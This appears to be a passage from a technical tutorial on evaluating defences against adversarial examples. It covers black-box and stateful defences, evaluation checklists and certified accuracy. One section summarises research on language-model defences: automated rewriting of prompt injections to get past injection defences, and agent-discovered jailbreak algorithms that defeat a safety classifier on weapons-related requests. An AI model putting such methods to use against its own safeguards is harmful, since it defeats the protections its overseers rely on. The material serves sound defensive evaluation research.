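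Agents are also worth taking seriously because they are cheap. In the March tests, attacking one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. As Carlini and colleagues point out, researchers rarely get credit for breaking a single defence, so published attacks tend to cover eight to thirteen at a time, and most defences are never tested by outsiders. An agent that broke a third of them for a few dollars each would expose many errors that nobody is now looking for. But a failed attack would be little evidence that a defence works, since the agent usually failed because it couldn't get the code to work.

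### The same lesson with language models

Developers of defences for language models have repeated many of the early mistakes. One common threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), most papers on prompt injection test their defences against a fixed set of hand-written injections, which is like testing an image classifier on a saved folder of adversarial images.

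*AutoDojo* uses a second language model to rewrite the injections for each defence, with only a few queries. It tested ten defences. On an agent built from GPT-4o-mini, five of them stopped almost all the fixed attacks, but the rewritten attacks succeeded against four of those five, all except Progent. Some defences that restrict the whole system, instead of filtering text or adding warnings to the prompt, gave real protection against the adaptive attack.

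*Claudini* (2026) automates the invention of attack algorithms. Without human involvement, an agent proposes a new white-box algorithm, runs it, and adds it to a pool that later attempts can build on. The researchers tested the results on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety model from OpenAI, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agent hadn't seen during the search. The best new algorithms succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with 50% or less for more than 30 existing methods. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the "minimum bar" for evaluating a defence. Croce and Hein took nearly the same position on AutoAttack six years earlier.

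An automated adaptive attack can also be little stronger than a fixed one. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, tried AutoDojo with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that the attack succeeded only slightly more often than the original injections. The paper therefore leaves AutoDojo out of its reported adaptive tests. It limits the finding to that attack and that model, and says a proper test would need a different attack strategy.

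## Is it enough to test a defence against an attacker who can only query it?

Suppose a company lets customers classify pictures over the internet but keeps the model's weights private. Nobody outside the company can run PGD on that model, so the company might reasonably ask why it should test against someone who can. Several recent defences are based on this reasoning and are designed to stop only attackers who rely on the model's answers.

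### Why researchers assume full knowledge

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. The method behind a defence is like the design of the cipher, so by the same argument the defence should work even if attackers know the method. The weights are more like the key, so a company can rely on keeping them secret without violating Kerckhoffs's principle.

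A model's weights make a poor secret key, though. The owner of a cipher can replace a key in seconds, but replacing a model's weights may take days of training, and images that fooled the old model will often fool the new one. The weights also have to be on every machine that runs the model. Even if nobody steals them, an attacker can partly copy the model from its answers, as Papernot and colleagues did using a model's labels for 6,400 images.

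If no adversarial example exists within the budget, no attacker can find one, whatever they know. A defence that is robust in the worst case is therefore also safe from weaker attackers.

A defence that is robust to white-box attacks is also robust to black-box ones, but it can pass a white-box test without being robust. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin point out in *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) that a defence with masked gradients can pass a white-box test and fail a black-box one, so a good evaluation includes both.

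### The case for a more limited attacker

Neither argument shows that a defence is useless if it fails against an attacker who has the model's weights. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, treat stopping query attacks as a separate goal from worst-case robustness, since the users of a real service see only its outputs. Their defence, AAA, changes the scores the model reports. A CIFAR-10 network with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy under 2,500 queries of Square Attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained network. They acknowledge that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness.

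Others doubt that real attackers behave like the ones in research papers. Gilmer and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), argued that most defence papers study abstract games with no clear link to a security problem. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down. Apruzzese and colleagues, in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), looked at phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector and found mostly simple tricks, such as blurred or altered logos.

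These are good reasons to doubt that white-box results predict losses in practice, but they don't justify testing with queries alone, because an attacker who blurs a logo isn't using a query-based method such as Square Attack either. The case for testing against a limited attacker is strongest when a service really hides its gradients and the defence makes attacks much harder. Testers need to measure whether the defence does this, using an attacker who knows about it.

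### Training a substitute on the defence's own labels

Black-box attackers can adapt too. Mahmood and colleagues re-tested nine recent defences against an attacker who had some of the training data and could query the defence for labels. The nine included k-Winners-Take-All, The Odds Are Odd and the diverse ensemble, all of which Tramèr and colleagues had broken with full access.

The attacker gets between 1% and 100% of the defence's training images and replaces the original labels with the ones the defence assigns. They train a small substitute network on these relabelled images, adding new images over four rounds as Papernot and colleagues did. They then run six gradient attacks on the substitute and send the resulting adversarial images to the defence. The substitute learns to imitate the whole defended system, including any processing of the image.

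Mahmood and colleagues measured how much each defence helped by subtracting an undefended network's accuracy from the defence's accuracy under the same type of attack. If the undefended network classifies 40% of the attacked images correctly and the defended one 60%, the defence gains 20 points. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker had all the training data, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points under every attack. Seven of the nine also gained less than 25 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. k-Winners-Take-All did about as well as no defence, or slightly worse.

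The best results came from BUZz, in which several networks each transform the image in a different secret way and the system rejects the image unless all the networks agree. Its largest version gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 under the momentum attack but lost 17 points of clean accuracy. BaRT, which applies a random series of transformations, gained more than 25 points on Fashion-MNIST, but the version with six transformations lost 15 points of clean accuracy.

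Three of the study's four researchers had helped to design BUZz, and they used the same attack set-up as in their earlier paper on it. BUZz was facing the kind of attacker it was built to stop, though this doesn't make the result wrong. The attacker also discarded every image that BUZz rejected, because the substitute had no label for "rejected". Mahmood and colleagues left open whether an attack that learned from the rejections would do better.

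The Odds Are Odd shows that a broken defence can still hinder some attackers. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced its robust accuracy to zero, yet against this more limited attacker it gained 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the momentum attack. On Fashion-MNIST, however, its average gain was only 2.32 points, so the company in the opening example couldn't have relied on it.

Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that use queries alone, partly because a little randomness seemed enough to stop them. The defences below try to stop those attacks.

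### Adding noise to the picture

The simplest method adds fresh random noise to every image before classifying it. Suppose Square Attack makes a useful change that lowers the true class's lead from 3.00 to 2.95, while the noise shifts each measurement of that lead by about 0.1. The attacker will see an improvement only about 64% of the time, and so will undo many good changes and keep many bad ones.

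Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, tested noise as a defence for a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). Without a defence, Square Attack succeeded on every image with up to 10,000 queries. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced the success rate to 89.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. With twice the noise, the success rate was 79.0% and the loss of clean accuracy was 3.4 points.

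An attacker who knows about the noise can send the same picture several times and average the scores. In the example, averaging 100 readings would give the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. Dashtbani and colleagues found that averaging 25 readings raised the attack's success rate to 97.0% against the weaker noise and 94.9% against the stronger.

### Watching for similar queries

A query attack sends many nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers rarely do. A stateful defence records past queries and compares each new one with them. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that compared each picture with the 50 most similar earlier pictures from the same account, and banned the account if the new picture was too close to them on average. Attackers could get round it by opening more accounts.

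Blacklight therefore keeps one record for all customers. For each picture, it rounds the pixel values, turns many segments into short codes and stores 50 of them. If a new picture shares too many codes with an old one, Blacklight does not classify it. To limit the record's size, Blacklight clears it about once a day. Its developers calculated that an attacker who waited for each clearing would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

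Attackers first tried to disguise their queries by rotating, shifting or adding noise to each one. This mostly failed, because small changes left the queries recognisably similar and large ones spoiled the attack's measurements. The Blacklight paper reported that no attack succeeded, and Feng and colleagues confirmed this result.

Feng and colleagues then noticed that an attacker can learn from a refusal that two pictures were too similar. Their attack uses early refusals to estimate how different two queries must be. It then makes its random changes and its steps large enough to pass, and replaces any query that the defence still refuses. They added this to six existing attacks and tested it on four stateful defences, which stayed on throughout. The best versions raised the success rate from close to 0% to almost 100% against all four.

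A defender could treat more pictures as similar, but would then wrongly refuse more customers, because some upload several shots of the same scene. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms. Feng and colleagues tried several changes to the existing defences, but their attacks still had high success rates.

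### Changing the scores but not the label

AAA misreports the lead of the top class without changing the picture or the label. It divides the possible leads into intervals, 6 units wide by default, and distorts the lead within each one. The table shows the target values in the first interval for two versions of AAA and for the Dashed Line Defense, a later method that switches between two readings.

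| True lead | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line, upper | Dashed Line, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Under AAA-linear, an attacker who lowers the true lead from 5 to 4 sees the lead shown rise from 1 to 2, and so undoes the change. The attacker can get around this by keeping changes that appear to raise the lead. Fu and colleagues used an attack that reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, and the accuracy of an ImageNet network defended with AAA-linear fell from 79.9% to 17.5%.

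Chen and colleagues designed AAA-sine to resist this reversal. As the true lead shrinks, the reported lead falls until the true lead is about 4.3, rises until the true lead is about 1.7, and then falls again. An ordinary attack, which tries to lower the reported lead, gets stuck in the first dip, and an attack that always tries to raise it gets stuck at the next peak.

An attack that switches between the two can escape from both. Fu and colleagues showed this in February 2026 in the test described earlier, and Dashtbani and colleagues published a similar idea in July as the Pendulum attack. When it switched after every ten consecutive failed steps, the Pendulum attack had a success rate of 81.4% against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.8% for ordinary Square Attack.

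AAA-sine raised the average number of queries for a successful attack from 115 to 2,946. From the bottom of a dip, the reported lead rises both towards the original image and away from it, so the attack may move back and forth several times before it succeeds. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 2,946 queries would still cost only about $7.

### The Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues proposed their own defence in the same paper. For a true lead $L$ between 0 and 6, it reports one of two values:

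$$1.8 + 0.7L \quad \text{or} \quad 1.8 - 0.3L .$$

The choice alternates from one narrow band of $L$ to the next, each 0.12 wide. Suppose the attacker moves from a true lead of 5, reported as 5.3, to one of 4.9, reported as 0.33. The attack keeps this apparently excellent result. Every further improvement within the band gives a higher reading, so the attack stops. Seeking higher readings instead doesn't help, because the attacker soon lands on an upper reading, from which raising the reading further leads back towards the original image.

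They tested it on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images with a limit of 2,500 queries. One network, WideResNet-50, kept 72.3% accuracy under ordinary Square Attack and 71.9% under the reversing version. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse image but does so less often as the attack goes on, lowered accuracy the most, to 60.9%.

This result is weaker than it looks because the attack behind it, simulated annealing, also does poorly against the undefended network. It left that network with 58.1% accuracy, while ordinary Square Attack left it with 1.6%. Fu and colleagues describe this supposed worst case as an equilibrium in which attacker and defender both use their best strategies, but testing four tactics can't establish that.

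None of the four makes use of the formula. An attacker who knows the settings can tell at once which of the two readings they are seeing, although Fu and colleagues say this is impossible. Upper readings are never below 1.8, and lower readings are never above it. A reported lead of 4.6 must therefore be an upper reading, so the true lead is (4.6 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4. A reported lead of 0.6 must be a lower one, so the true lead is (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4. The same pattern repeats in every later interval, so one line of arithmetic should remove the defence and let the attacker run ordinary Square Attack as if the model were undefended. The defence is safe only while its settings are secret, and Kerckhoffs warned against relying on that kind of secrecy.

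### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues' defence multiplies all the logits in each query by a new random number, for example between 0.5 and 10. This never changes the label, but it makes the reported lead unreliable. The earlier cat picture has logits of 4, 2 and 1. If the attacker changes them to 3.8, 2.2 and 1, the true lead falls from 2 to 1.6. But if the random numbers for the two queries are 2 and 5, the reported lead rises from 4 to 8.

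With this range, ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 59.9% of CIFAR-10 images, and with a range of 0.5 to 1,000 it succeeded on 43.1%. Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method but not the random numbers. When this attacker averaged 100 answers to the same picture, the success rates rose to 74.1% and 73.2%, respectively. They argue that the extra queries would make the attack easier to detect, which is plausible because the attacker keeps sending the same picture.

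Averaging may not be necessary. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, the service returns the scaled logits, and Croce and Hein's DLR loss doesn't depend on scale. Dividing the lead by the gap between the first and third logits gives 0.67 before the change and 0.57 after it, whatever the random numbers were, so the attacker can tell from a single answer that the change helped. The tests didn't include this loss. It would be harder to use if the service returned rounded probabilities, because a large multiplier can make all but the top one round to zero.

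### Gradient Confusion

In October 2026, Javeri and colleagues proposed a defence in which the service uses its own weights to work out, for each query, which direction would actually help an attacker. It then adjusts the probabilities so that an attacker who measures them infers a different direction, while the top label stays the same. The defence uses no randomness and no fixed formula for the lead, and it adds about 15% to the running time.

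The defence cut the success rate of Square Attack, limited to 1,000 queries, from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 network. AAA-sine cut it to 43.4% and Random Logit Scaling to 47.3%. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet transformer, the defence cut the rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA-sine cut it further, to 26.7%. The defence also distorts the probabilities, which is a drawback for customers who use them. On ImageNet, the absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average, about twice as much as with AAA. This exceeds the defence's stated limit of 0.5, possibly because the program rescales the probabilities after applying the limit.

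Javeri and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16, but both came from work on other defences. One averaged ten answers per step and succeeded on 24.0% of images. Averaging can't help when the defence gives the same answer every time, and it uses up the queries ten times as fast. The other, the Pendulum attack, was designed for AAA's regular ups and downs and succeeded on 30.1%. Javeri and colleagues treat 30.1% as the worst case, although ordinary Square Attack under ℓ∞ had reached 33.8% on the same model. They don't state the norm used for the adaptive tests, so the figures may not be strictly comparable, but these attacks provide almost no evidence about an attacker who has studied this defence.

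The paper's measurements suggest that such an attacker could make progress. On CIFAR-10, the misleading direction was on average 25° to 28° away from the true one. A step in any direction less than 90° from the true one still lowers the true lead if the step is small enough. By the paper's theory, an angle of 28° would give a random search the wrong result for about one small step in six, which should slow an attack more than stop it. The angle can't fully explain the protection, since AAA's angles were only 8° to 10° and it still stopped more than half of the attacks. A test with 10,000 queries would show how much of the protection lasts.

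The table lists attack success rates for the four defences at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, assuming the last adapted test also used that budget. The rows use different networks and limits, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Network | Query limit | No defence | Ordinary Square Attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 100% | 45.8% | 81.4%, designed for this defence |
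| Random Logit Scaling (0.5 to 10) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 100% | 59.9% | 74.1%, general method for random defences |
| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,500 | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1%, general search method |
| Gradient Confusion | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,000 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 30.1%, borrowed from work on AAA |

Only AAA-sine has faced an attack built around its particular weakness, and it did worst.

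### The label is still there

All four defences leave the model's predicted label unchanged, which is their main attraction for customers but also means they do nothing against an attacker who ignores the scores. Fu et al. and Dashtbani et al. both acknowledge this. Chen et al. thought it mattered little because label-only attacks needed thousands of queries, while score-based attacks needed dozens.

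That gap has narrowed. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, RayS needed 328 queries to break about half of the images on an undefended ImageNet network at 8/255, well below the 13/255 used to test these defences. RayS uses only the predicted labels, so altering the scores without changing the labels would not affect it. Its success rate is higher than the 33.8% that Javeri and colleagues report for Square Attack with 1,000 queries, although the comparison is rough because the networks differ.

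These defences don't hinder transfer attackers either. The attacker in *Beware the Black-Box* trains a substitute model using only the labels the classifier returns, and none of these defences would change those labels.

### What a black-box claim can say

A black-box test can show how many more queries an attacker needs when a defence is in place. For example, Dashtbani and colleagues tested AAA-sine on one CIFAR-10 network against the Pendulum attack, with an attacker who could see scores. The defence raised the average number of queries in a successful attack from about 115 to about 2,900, and stopped 19% of attacks from succeeding within 10,000 queries. These results don't show that the network is robust, even to black-box attacks in general.

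Protecting a model against one kind of black-box attack can weaken its protection against another. Zimmer and Karame found that a lower learning rate during training improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while a higher one improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. A higher rate tends to produce a smoother model, which forces a query attacker to use a larger perturbation. But the surrogate models used in transfer attacks are usually smooth too, and adversarial images made on them transfer better to a smooth target. Researchers who claim robustness should therefore state whether the attacker has training data or a similar model, and whether the target returns logits, rounded probabilities or only a label.

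It should also give the query limit and say whether the service checks for similar queries across accounts. A curve of success rate against number of queries is more useful than a single success rate, but a flat curve can mislead. Ordinary Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine rose only from 44.0% at 1,000 queries to 46.2% at 10,000, yet the Pendulum attack reached 81.4%. Dashtbani and colleagues cite a similarly flat curve as evidence that Random Logit Scaling gives "genuine robustness", although averaging pushed the success rate above 70% in the same paper.

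The attacker in the test should know the defence's method and its fixed settings, and lack only the weights and any fresh random numbers. The evaluation should include at least one label-only attack, even for a defence that alters only scores, because a real attacker can ignore the scores. A claim of robustness from this test holds only while the weights stay secret. Someone who obtains them can run the network without the altered scores or the query checks, and so attack an undefended model.

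## What should a report of a defence's robustness contain?

Nobody can try every permitted perturbation, so a reader of a defence paper has to judge whether its attacks were good enough. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for this, based on mistakes they had seen in real evaluations. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the few defences to have held up, doesn't meet every item. But each of the main items guards against a particular way of misjudging a defence's robustness.

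### What to demand, and why

**A precise threat model** makes the claim testable. Without a stated norm, budget and attacker, either no experiment can contradict the claim or almost any experiment can. The threat model also limits which attacks can refute the claim. If the claim is robustness up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, an ℓ∞ attack may show that the defence is of little use, but it doesn't refute the claim. The threat model should also list anything the defender keeps secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they got.

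**An adaptive attack** is needed because a defence may stop only the attacks that already exist. Carlini compares such a defence to a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which anyone can break by moving the letters back 13 places. Changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack, but the new cipher is no safer. A paper should therefore explain which attack seemed most likely to work against its defence and what happened when the researchers tried it. For the same reason, it should compare the defence with earlier ones using the lowest accuracy anyone has found for them, not the accuracy first reported.

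**Released code and weights** let other people find mistakes. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long reimplementing the defences they studied in 2018 as attacking them. The weights should be the ones used in the paper, since a retrained model may behave differently.

**Running attacks to convergence** rules out the possibility that they failed only because they stopped too early. Researchers usually check for convergence by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds on more images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient attacks generally converge in fewer than 1,000 steps, although in one case researchers needed a million. The report should give the number of steps, step size and number of restarts, and explain how the researchers chose them.

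**Per-image worst-case results**, as used in AutoAttack, prevent a weak attack from raising a defence's score. They also prevent a common confusion, where defence A does better against one attack and defence B does better against another. That comparison means little if one of the attacks is weak.

### Signs that an attack has failed

An attacker with an unlimited budget can replace a cat with a photograph of a dog, so an attack without a limit should succeed on every image. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to random guessing or below. Passing these tests shows only that the attack can find very large changes. The models with imbalanced gradients passed them, but PGD still overestimated the robustness of one model by 28 points.

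Taking more steps shouldn't weaken an attack either. If PGD does worse than FGSM, its step size may be too large, or the gradients may point the wrong way. Doubling the number of steps doesn't show whether an attack has converged or is stuck, because PGD with a zero gradient gives the same result after 100 steps as after 200.

Black-box attacks shouldn't outperform white-box ones. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this image by image, because a gradient attack can succeed more often on average and still fail on images where a query attack succeeds. This check fails when a defence blocks both kinds of attack, which happens most often with defences that make random choices. It can also miss gradients that are only partly blocked, as it did with MeanSparse.

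### What one line of code hid

Sabre, a defence that filters the image before classifying it, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. Its paper reported that attacks at 8/255 succeeded on only 11% of CIFAR-10 images. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found several warning signs in the Sabre paper's results. Accuracy was 92.66% at a budget of 0.5, far above random guessing. A speech classifier with the defence was more accurate under 20 steps of PGD (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%). PGD with 100 steps was less effective than FGSM.

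One line in the evaluation code weakened the attack. It wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA, the standard remedy for a missing gradient, even though the filter had a usable one. BPDA replaced that gradient with the much cruder gradient of the identity function. When Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10.

Sabre's developers changed the code three times in response, and Carlini broke each new version.

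| Version | What blocked the attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA around a filter that didn't need it | Removed BPDA | 0% |
| Second | A rounding step whose gradient pointed the wrong way | Added BPDA | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels inside the denoising network | Skipped the rounding while attacking | 0% |
| Fourth | Unclear, but PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

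On MNIST, the second version resisted most attacks because it turned every pixel black or white. The attack succeeded 21% of the time, but a 2017 paper had reported only 13% against such rounding alone.

The developers replied that the argument about grey pictures was sound in theory but didn't guarantee that an attack would find adversarial examples. That is true, and it is why the 92.66% was a warning. Adversarial examples had to exist at that budget, so results from an attack that missed them were weak evidence about smaller budgets. The developers also said they had taken "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image.

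The case also shows why weights matter as well as code. Carlini had to train a CIFAR-10 model to test the second version, and the developers objected that the defence needed different settings for that model. When they released their own model, Carlini broke it the same day.

### Automatic warnings

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned some of these signs into measurements that a program can make. Each of the six has a suggested repair:

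1. **Missing gradient.** The gradient is zero or the calculation gives an error. Use BPDA.
2. **Unstable loss.** The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, across 100 random points extremely close to the image. Average over many points.
3. **Silent success.** The attack found an adversarial example but then moved away and returned a failure. Keep the best image found.
4. **Unfinished search.** The last ten steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement. Use more steps or larger ones.
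5. **Failed transfer.** The image fools the simplified model under attack but not the real defence. Attack the whole defence.
6. **Failed unlimited attack.** Change the loss.

The third fault was in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. A person still has to make the last two repairs, because no program can yet decide how to rewrite the loss.

The researchers tried the method on seven defences, using 100 images for each. The table shows robust accuracy under the original attack, the better of two standard Auto-PGD attacks, and the repaired attack.

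| Defence | Warnings for the original attack | Original | Auto-PGD | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 4, 6 | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector using noise and short attacks (one part) | 4, 6 | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 1, 5 | 74% | 51% | 1% |
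| Detector with an extra "rejected" class | 4, 6 | 75% | 2% | 3% |

No warnings appeared for an undefended network or an adversarially trained one, where PGD was already working. Two of the warnings remained for k-Winners-Take-All after the repairs. They were correct, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced similar models' accuracy almost to zero.

The sixth warning is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues got it for all six of the more robust models they tested, five of them from RobustBench, and called those evaluations unreliable. But one of the six was RobustBench's 2019 record holder, whose best-known robust accuracy is still 59.53%. An attack can apparently get stuck at very large distances and still work well at 8/255. The warning is therefore a reason to try another attack, but it isn't evidence that the reported figure is very inaccurate. The absence of warnings rules out only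 these six faults.

### Planting an adversarial example

Another approach is to test the attack on a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds one. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

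1. Make many slightly changed copies that lie well inside the perturbation budget, and a few that lie exactly on its edge.
2. Run all the copies through the defended network, stopping before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to label the original and the inner copies "0" and the edge copies "1". If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Attack the new model with the method from the original evaluation. Every edge copy is an adversarial example within the budget, so a good attack should find one.
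5. Try about as many random changes as the attack had steps. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Detectors need an extra test in which the attack must find an image that the detector *rejects*. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the ordinary test by luck, but it is unlikely to pass both.

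The original attacks failed the test for 11 of 13 published defences. Nobody had previously broken two of those 11. For one of the two, the original attack found the planted examples for only 4% of images, which Zimmermann and colleagues traced to network settings that kept changing during the attack. Holding those settings constant and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence used a detector, which the original attack had ignored. Attacking both the classifier and the detector reduced its robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

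The two original attacks that passed were also flawed. One tried to move each image away from the label the model had predicted, even if that label was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this flaw because the planted model never makes mistakes on clean images. For the other attack, the test was too easy, since random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time.

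A failed test doesn't show that the defence is weak, or even that the attack is useless against it. Four of the improved attacks failed the test but still broke their defences. A good attack can also fail when the test has very few planted examples, so the evaluator has to adjust the difficulty. The evaluator also has to redesign the test for classifiers without an ordinary last layer. The test is still one of the most useful checks available, because it works for any kind of attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used it to discover that the original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" was unreliable.

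### Certified accuracy

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy gives a lower bound. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and has been proved to classify the same way under every perturbation within the budget.

Randomised smoothing is a way to obtain such proofs for large networks. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the label the network gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an image like this:

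1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a cautious estimate $p$ of that label's true share, low enough to have at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If $p$ is above one half, certify the label for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Otherwise, the procedure returns no answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a fraction $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies.

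Suppose σ is 0.25 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat". The cautious estimate is about 89.7%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.897)$ is about 1.26, and the certified distance is 0.32. The formula works because a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which possible classifier would lose the most "cat" answers from the move. It is a linear one, with its boundary at right angles to δ, and its share of "cat" answers falls to

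$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the worst case, this share is about 68% for a perturbation of size 0.2, so "cat" still wins, and it falls to 50% at size 0.32. For any real network, the share is at least this high.

On ImageNet, the best noise level for each distance gave these results:

| ℓ2 distance | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
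| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics card. The certified distances are also small for such large images. Spread evenly over the image, an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 changes each value by only a third of a step on the 0–255 scale, whereas the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows ℓ2 distances up to about 6.1.

A gap usually remains between certified accuracy and accuracy under the best attack. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples, but certificates can also underestimate robustness. Smoothing uses only the count of labels, so it must assume the worst classifier that could have produced that count. The number of samples also limits the distance it can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified distance at σ = 0.25 is only about 0.95, although the classifier might give that label to every possible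 image. Other methods calculate the range of values that each layer could produce, and the overestimates can build up from layer to layer. Exact methods avoid this, but in 2019 they couldn't handle networks beyond a moderate size.

The certified and empirical bounds on robust accuracy must use the same norm. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) compares ℓ2 certificates with ℓ∞ attacks, and attributes the wider gap between them at large budgets to that mismatch. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) has a better format. It reports clean accuracy, along with certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budgets.

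The comparison also checks the certificate, since an attack that breaks a certified image proves there is a fault in the proof or the code. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reported that accuracy under AutoAttack was above certified accuracy at every budget, which is consistent with a sound certificate. But an attack may miss the examples that would expose a fault. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore trains networks with hidden adversarial examples that PGD rarely finds, and it exposed bugs in three established verification programs. The team behind α,β-CROWN, one of the three, later proposed SoundnessBench for the field's annual competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench case had a hidden example, so a program that reported a proof probably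 had a bug.

### The comparison with ordinary models

In VanillaBench, published in July 2026, Bunzel asks researchers to report the difference in clean accuracy between the defended model and an ordinary one. Readers of most papers can't tell whether a defended model with 84% clean accuracy has lost two points or ten.

The measured loss of accuracy depends on which ordinary model developers compare with their defended one. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the average loss is 7.6 points against a network of similar design and 12.0 points against the best published classifier, which reaches 99.5%. On ImageNet, the corresponding losses are 8.5 and 17.9 points. Comparing similar networks comes closer to isolating the defence's effect on accuracy, but the best classifier is more relevant to a company that could use any model. A good report gives both figures. Bunzel's matches between similar networks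 are approximate, which developers can avoid by training their own network once without the defence.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose a team has built a purifier for CIFAR-10. It rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels and repairs the image with a small denoising network, and then an adversarially trained classifier labels the result. The system is deterministic. The team claims robustness to untargeted attacks at ℓ∞ 8/255 from an attacker who has all the code and weights. The team picks 1,000 test images at random before running any attack.

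The table lists invented results in the order the team runs the attacks. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier has labelled it correctly under every attack so far.

| Attack | Accuracy under this attack | Worst case so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| A. Random noise, 10,000 tries per image | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| B. PGD, 100 steps, default settings | 87.5% | 86.0% |
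| C. Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 63.2% | 63.1% |
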